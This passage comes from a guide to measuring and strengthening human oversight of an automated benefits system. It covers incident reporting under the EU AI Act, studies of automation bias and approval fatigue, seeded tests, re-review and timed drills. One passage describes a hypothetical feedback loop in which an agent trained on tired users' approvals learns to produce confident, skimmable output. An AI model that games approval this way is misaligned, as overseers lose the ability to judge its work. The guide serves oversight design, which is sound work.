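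4. Staff check a random 300 of the remaining 9,300 to see whether both versions misread the payslip. If they find no such case, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the group, or 93 people, are still affected.

If the log had no version numbers and the agency didn't know which payslips were involved, it would have to recheck all 108,000 decisions from those days. At half an hour each, that would take 54,000 hours, or well over a year for the same 38 people.

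### Reversing decisions and telling people

Reviewers should begin with people who have no other income and pay them the same day, before anyone has worked out the exact arrears. Most of the other corrections can go through in bulk. But a bulk correction is another automated decision about thousands of people, so staff should first try it on 50 cases and check each result by hand. They also need to exclude anyone whose case a reviewer has already corrected, or those people will be paid twice.

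Overpayments require more caution. The agency can correct future payments after giving notice, but it shouldn't automatically demand back money that people received because of its own mistake and have probably spent. The benefit law determines whether the agency may recover the money at all.

A wrong refusal can cause harm that paying arrears doesn't undo. The claimant may have borrowed at high interest or fallen behind on rent, and another office may have withdrawn free school meals because of the same decision. The agency should send the correction to every organization that received the original decision, and offer to write to the claimant's landlord or lender.

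The agency should also write to everyone it knows was affected, without waiting for them to complain. The letter should explain in plain language what went wrong, what the right decision is and when the money will arrive. It should also give the phone number of a person who can discuss further losses. If the deadline for an appeal has passed, the agency should reopen the appeal period where the law allows. To reach the 93 people it may have missed, it can write to everyone else in the group and offer to check their cases on request.

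### Reporting serious incidents

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority. As lawmakers adopted it in 2024, the article requires a report as soon as the provider has established that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. It also sets final deadlines, which run from the day the provider or the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

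| Type of incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| A widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The provider can send an incomplete report first and add the details later.

It isn't obvious whether a thousand wrong benefit decisions would count as a serious incident. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* (2025) summarises the Commission's draft guidance, whose definition includes deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and violations of fundamental rights. The agency's errors might meet that definition if a claimant ended up in hospital because she couldn't buy food, or if they discriminated against one group. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), these reports are meant to give authorities an early warning, which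 is a good reason to report doubtful cases.

The provider must also investigate and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, its investigation must not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. An emergency stop is still allowed, but engineers should save a complete copy of version 3.3, with its settings and logs, before they replace it.

Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act from the main high-risk rules, so the delay to those rules may not cover it. The agency will probably learn of a fault before its supplier does, so timely reporting also depends on the agency. If it takes a week to tell the supplier about an incident with a 15-day deadline, the supplier has only eight days left to report it.

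## Finding out whether reviewers catch faults

The invented benefits agency assumes that its reviewers catch 80% of the faulty decisions they open, but nobody has measured this. Experiments suggest that the true figure could be much lower and depends a good deal on the kind of fault.

### How often people approve faulty outputs

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, tested whether human overseers stop an AI system from discriminating (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). It asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose whom to hire or lend money to. The applicants were 528 members of the public who had taken a five-minute arithmetic test and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. Each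 professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if a chosen applicant had scored well or repaid more.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account and strongly favoured men. The rest had advice from a "fair" AI that used neither. The researchers explained to both groups with AI advice how their AI worked, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals were still as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Germans tended to prefer German applicants and Italians tended to prefer Italian ones, and some people overrode fair advice to suit their own preferences.

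Inattention is only part of the explanation. The generic AI predicted performance more accurately (about 91%, compared with 85%), so professionals who followed it could expect to earn more. Participants also put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. So an overseer may notice a discriminatory recommendation and still accept it if her employer rewards the result.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations with help from simulated AI models that preferred applicants of particular races. People's decisions mirrored the AI's bias, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. The bias fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which is designed to detect unconscious preferences.

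People also miss mistakes that they have good reason to correct. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each worked on six Python tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. In a third of the tasks the code was correct, in a third it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in a third it had a "silent" defect, which broke one of the requirements but passed the checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

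Reviewers' confidence is therefore a poor measure of how well they work. Time spent was more informative. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though repairing a defect also takes time. Of the 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed another, ten said they had checked more thoroughly on the task where they succeeded. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The study had only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, but the result supports the agency's plan to hire caseworkers and teach them about the AI.

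Faults are also harder to find when they are rare. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search cluttered images for a target. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

Reading benefit claims is a different task, but the agency should look for the same effect. At setting B, 43% of alerts point to real faults, so reviewers see faults often. Auditors who check random decisions see a fault in only one case in 100, so they may be more likely to miss it. The agency would then underestimate how many mistakes its system makes. If the provider halves the number of faults, the share of correct alerts falls to 27%, and the reviewers' catch rate may fall too.

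### Why some faults are easier to catch

The programmers readily dealt with code that failed the automatic checks. The experiment made this easy, since a comment explained the failure and nobody could finish until the checks passed. But human review also worked quickly at Kenwood High School, where safety staff cancelled the gun alert within two minutes. They had a single question to answer about a picture.

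Review seems to work best when the reviewer can see the evidence of a fault and knows what to look for. In case 48213, a reviewer who sees the two identical payslips side by side will probably spot the double counting. If the screen shows only "income above the limit, 94% confidence", she has nothing to compare it with. A refusal made without considering a disability certificate is even harder to catch, because nothing in the decision shows that the certificate is missing.

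Seeing a failure may also make people more alert, though perhaps not for long. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The effect is uncertain because the first result comes from 12 people and the second from six, and because participants across the whole experiment did about equally well before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%).

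### Whether oversight can make things worse

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies. Drawing on evidence that people oversee algorithms poorly, he argued that most people cannot do what these policies ask of them. As a result, he argued, the policies legitimise flawed systems. A promise of human review makes a faulty or controversial algorithm easier to adopt, and when it fails, the reviewer can be blamed instead of the officials who chose it. Green proposed that agencies show, before they use an algorithm, that it suits the task and that the planned oversight works, and that they open this evidence to public review.

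In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) accepts that oversight is unreliable, but thinks critics and lawmakers focus too much on one person and one machine. Professionals develop their judgement by talking to colleagues, to the developers and to the people their decisions affect. An AI system that always sounds certain may discourage them from asking anyone else. The essay is theoretical and reports no measurements, so it doesn't refute Green, but it suggests practical changes, such as giving reviewers time to discuss hard cases.

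EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarises the Joint Research Centre's experiment, concludes that human oversight needs support from fair system design, staff training and clear rules on when to override. Green takes a similar position but puts the burden of proof on the agency, which seems fair for a benefits system. If reviewers stop more than 100 wrong decisions a day, removing the reviewers would hurt people, but the agency can't use this as a defence until it has counted how many they stop.

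Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities it requires. An agent keeps asking its user for permission, and nearly every request is harmless, so she starts approving them without reading them closely. This is known as approval fatigue. She also does less of the work herself, so she loses skill and no longer knows exactly what the agent has done. When it makes a serious mistake, she is poorly prepared to notice or repair it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

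A developer could make the problem worse by training its agent on these approvals. If tired users approve output that sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will reward the agent for producing more of that output. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential feedback loop and don't claim to have observed it. Their evidence for the wider argument comes from older research on automation, users' own accounts, and early studies of how AI use affects thinking.

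They also answer three objections:

- People may adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns something for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that she has to authorise while it is running.
- Better explanations and logs might be enough. They agree that these help, but note that a tired person may not read them, and that no display can shorten a long shift.
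- Better-aligned AI might make oversight unnecessary. They consider this unproven, and point out that training on human preferences relies on the judgement of the same tired people.

In Anthropic's test, paid testers stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. This is some evidence of approval fatigue, though the test did not separate fatigue from other causes.

But permission requests are only one part of oversight. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they also set limits before an agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. The developers did much of this oversight before anything could go wrong, but the interviews can't show how many faults it prevented. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide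 to what it would do, which is risky if the agent departs from the plan.

Many organisations may not be collecting evidence that could settle such questions. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing, but none described a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after launch. Yesil says that oversight "vanishes" when the software goes live, but the finding is best read as a warning about what hospitals publish, since a hospital may have had a mechanism that the study didn't mention. The article does not name the review, so readers can't check how the 12 studies were chosen.

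### Remedies and the evidence for them

The most direct protection against automation bias is to have the reviewer record her own answer before she sees the AI's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this because seeing the AI's answer first anchors the reviewer's judgement, and because auditors can then compare the two answers. The agency's auditors already work this way. Doing the same for every alert would raise the review time from 12 minutes to 30, so setting B would need 37 reviewers at work instead of 15.

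In a quicker version, the reviewer enters only the fact on which the decision depends. In case 48213, she would add up the payslips and type in the claimant's income before seeing the system's figure. Her figure would be half the system's, and the software could highlight the difference. People may not welcome such steps. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users like systems less when the design reduces their reliance on the AI.

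Showing reviewers the AI's reasons has a weaker record. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, each recommendation came with a table of how each characteristic had counted, so users of the generic AI could see that it graded men higher for being men. They still followed its advice as often as others followed the fair AI's. Everyone with an AI saw a table, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done worse without one. Mitchell and colleagues warn that explanations can be wrong and can create misplaced trust. A confidence score of 94% would have reassured a reviewer about a wrong decision. Showing the payslips and the tax record is probably more useful than showing the system's argument about them.

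Reducing the number of approval requests is promising where most of them need no judgement. Mitchell and colleagues suggest defining what an agent may do alone, having software verify whatever a machine can verify, and letting people review whole units of finished work. A benefits agent that takes 300 actions on a case might then request approval only three times, for example before it changes bank details. But grouping works only if the grouped actions can wait for review.

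Breaks and rotation are sensible for people who read alerts all day, and the agency already moves its 38 staff between alerts and audits. Nobody has shown how much this kind of rotation improves a reviewer's catch rate. The agency could find out by comparing results from the first and last hours of a shift.

A second reader helps less than multiplying the two readers' miss rates would suggest, because some faults are hard for everyone. Programmers resolved from 8% of silent defects on one task to 75% on another. Suppose half of an agency's faults were as hard as those in the first task and the other half were as easy as those in the second. One reader would catch about 42% of them. If two readers' misses were unrelated, together they would catch 66%. But both would struggle with the same hard half, so they would actually catch 55%. Once both have decided, they can discuss the case, which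 also gives them the contact with colleagues that Banks values.

The agency can also show reviewers their own results, as EU Policy Lab recommends. In the programming experiment, participants resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing which of their solutions had failed. Practice may account for some of the improvement, and their confidence became no more accurate. The agency can give this feedback only if it knows the right answer to some of the cases reviewers handle.

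### Seeded tests

Airport security software tests screeners by projecting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags, then shows them whether they found or missed the false threat. A benefits agency can test its reviewers in a similar way by placing cases with known faults in their queue. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting such errors, among other remedies, and suggest that reviewers who miss them should take a break, change tasks or get more training.

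The invented agency could run its seeded tests like this:

1. An analyst collects faults that audits and appeals have confirmed, and changes the names, dates and other personal details.
2. She chooses a mix that resembles the agency's real faults, including difficult ones and cases where the system ignored a document.
3. She adds an equal number of sound decisions with realistic false alarms. Without them, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.
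4. The software puts five faulty and five sound test cases into the queue each working day, at varying times and with ordinary-looking alerts.
5. The case-management software keeps test cases out of the payment file, the post and the agency's statistics. Staff check this block before every round.
6. After the reviewer has decided, the screen tells her that the case was a test and explains any fault she missed.

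Ten test cases a day, at 12 minutes each, take two hours of staff time. They make up less than 3% of the queue, so they hardly change how often reviewers see a fault. A classroom test in which almost every case was faulty would make reviewers look better at catching faults.

After 20 working days, the agency has results for 100 seeded faults. If the reviewers caught 80, their estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 71% to 87%. With 400 seeded faults and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to between 76% and 84%.

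The total can hide large differences between types of fault. Suppose 50 of the seeded faults had visible contradictions, such as a duplicated payslip, and reviewers caught 48 of them. In the other 50, the system had ignored evidence, and reviewers caught 32. If 70% of the agency's real faults are of the harder kind, the reviewers' catch rate on real work is closer to 74% than 80%:

**0.3 × 96% + 0.7 × 64% = 74%**

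Seeded tests can include only the kinds of fault the agency already knows about. Reviewers are therefore likely to catch a new kind of fault, such as one introduced by a new version of the model, less often than they catch the seeded ones.

The results are also too few to rank individual reviewers, because each of the 17 gets only about six seeded faults a month. A reviewer whose true catch rate is 80% has a 10% chance of missing at least three of the six. If all 17 were this good, one or two would still look bad in an average month through luck alone. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a measure tends to lose its value once people work towards it. The agency should tell reviewers that it plants test cases, keep the results out of pay and promotion decisions, and look at individuals' results only over many months.

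The same tests can show whether a remedy works. For example, the agency could randomly choose half its reviewers to enter the claimant's income before they see the system's figure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 70% to 80%, it would need about 290 seeded faults in each half. At five a day, that would take nearly six months, so the agency should either seed more each day during the trial or test only remedies that might have a large effect.

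Auditors also need to be tested with planted faults. If 200 daily audits normally include two faults, planting five more a day would raise the fault rate from 1% to more than 3%, which could make auditors more alert than usual. Planting one a day is less likely to have this effect, although it takes five months to plant 100.

### Reviewing real decisions again

Reviewers may learn to recognise test cases, perhaps because the invented names look odd. Independent re-review checks their work on real cases. A second person decides the same case without knowing what the first reviewer or the AI decided.

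*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), a study of decisions by clinical AI, uses a careful version of this method. Its annotators can't see which system produced an output or how an automated judge rated it. They see an overseer's proposed correction only after locking their ratings of what followed, so it can't influence those ratings. Senior reviewers then recheck a random sample of the items.

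The cases for re-review should also be a random sample. According to *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), clinicians are likely to miss important kinds of failure if they check messages unsystematically, and they make errors from fatigue if they have to read every one.

At setting B, the agency's reviewers open 348 alerts a day, of which 150 concern real faults. If they correct 120 of those and wrongly overturn four sound decisions, they leave 224 decisions unchanged. Re-reviewers could check a random ten of these each day, which would take five hours. Over 20 days, they would check 200 decisions and should find about 27 faults. That implies roughly 600 missed faults among the month's 4,480 unchanged decisions. The reviewers would correct 2,400 faults in the same period, so their catch rate would be 2,400 ÷ 3,000, or 80%.

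Re-reviewers make mistakes too. If they overlook a fifth of the faults, they will find 21 instead of 27, and the estimate will rise to 83%. A senior caseworker should therefore check some of the cases where the reviewer and re-reviewer agreed, and all those where they disagreed. The agency should also re-review a sample of corrections, since some will have replaced a right decision with a wrong one.

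Override rates are much easier to collect, but they don't prove that oversight works, though some organisations may be tempted to present them as proof. The table shows why, using two invented teams that receive the same alerts.

| Per day | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts opened | 348 | 348 |
| Faulty decisions corrected, out of 150 | 120 | 60 |
| Sound decisions wrongly overturned, out of 198 | 4 | 64 |
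| Override rate | 36% | 36% |
| Reviewers' catch rate | 80% | 40% |

The second team does more harm than good by this count, because it creates 64 new faults and removes 60. A change in the override rate is still worth investigating, but only seeded tests or re-review can show what caused it.

The test results should lead to changes. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* suggests looking for new alert thresholds, improved AI responses and growing agreement between automated and human evaluation. But growing agreement could also mean that reviewers have begun to copy the AI. The agency can tell the difference by checking whether reviewers agree with the AI just as often on seeded faults.

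### Timed drills

The agency can use its logs to measure how quickly everyday corrections take effect. If 114 of the day's 120 corrections reach the payment file, the post room or the bank before the harm would occur, the agency acts in time on 95% of the faults it catches.

Logs contain too few emergencies to show whether staff could stop the system at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, so the agency needs drills. A drill might begin with a planted alert that a new model version is misreading payslips. An observer records when each step happens:

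| Step | Invented result | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| The alert appears | 3:00 | 0 minutes |
| The senior reviewer opens it | 3:08 | 8 minutes |
| She decides to hold the affected decisions | 3:25 | 25 minutes |
| The hold takes effect | 3:55 | 55 minutes |
| The fallback sends its first test payment | 4:20 | 80 minutes |

In this drill, the longest delay came after the reviewer had made her decision. Her account had lost its permission to hold a class of decisions, so she had to wake the engineer on call. In a real failure causing 400 faults a day, about 15 wrong decisions would have gone out in those 55 minutes. A drill in office hours would probably have missed the problem, because an engineer would have been at the next desk.

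Staff should run most drills on a copy of the system so that claimants don't lose money because of a drill. At least once or twice a year, they should also briefly hold real decisions at a quiet hour, because the live system may lack permissions that work on the copy. They should also practise ending the hold and check that every waiting decision goes out exactly once.

Even if 20 drills in a row meet the deadline, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%. The agency should vary the drills by including a missing manager, a failed phone system or a supplier that doesn't answer.

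### The share of faults stopped in time

The agency now has the three figures it needs to estimate how well the whole arrangement works:

**monitor's catch rate × reviewers' catch rate × share corrected in time = share of faults stopped**

**75% × 80% × 95% = 57%**

Of the 200 wrong decisions a day, the monitor flags 150, reviewers catch 120 of those, and 114 corrections arrive in time. People suffer the effects of the other 86. A report that mentioned only that 95% of corrections arrive in time would be true but very misleading.

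The multiplication is correct only if each figure describes the faults that passed the previous step. For instance, the reviewers' catch rate must come from faults that the monitor would flag, because unflagged ones may be harder to recognise. The result is also uncertain because each figure is an estimate. With the monitor's figure based on three months of audits and the reviewers' on 100 seeded tests, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 64%.

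Managers can use the calculation to decide what to improve:

| Invented change | Faults stopped a day |
|---|---|
| No change | 114 |
| Reviewers' catch rate rises from 80% to 90% | 128 |
| Monitor's catch rate rises from 75% to 85% | 129 |
| Every correction arrives in time | 120 |
| The monitor switches to setting A, and reviewers' catch rate falls to 65% | 111 |

Perfect reviewers would stop only about 143 faults a day, because they never see the 50 that the monitor misses.

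Staff can check the estimate directly against the audit sample. A month of 6,000 audits should include about 60 faulty decisions, and staff can look up how many of them the ordinary process stopped in time. They need to withhold each auditor's finding until the reviewer has decided or the deadline is close. Otherwise the audit will improve the result it is measuring. If the process stopped 34 of the 60, the share is again 57%, but with an interval of 44% to 68%. After three months, the margin would be about seven points either way.

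The agency should repeat the calculation for its most serious faults, because an average of 57% could hide a much lower figure for people with no other income. When the agency holds every decision to stop such a person's payment until someone has reviewed it, no fault goes unreviewed because the monitor missed it, and any fault a reviewer catches is nearly always corrected in time. The result then depends almost entirely on the reviewers. But most held decisions are sound, so reviewers see faults less often than in the ordinary alert queue, and the agency can't assume that they will still catch 80%.
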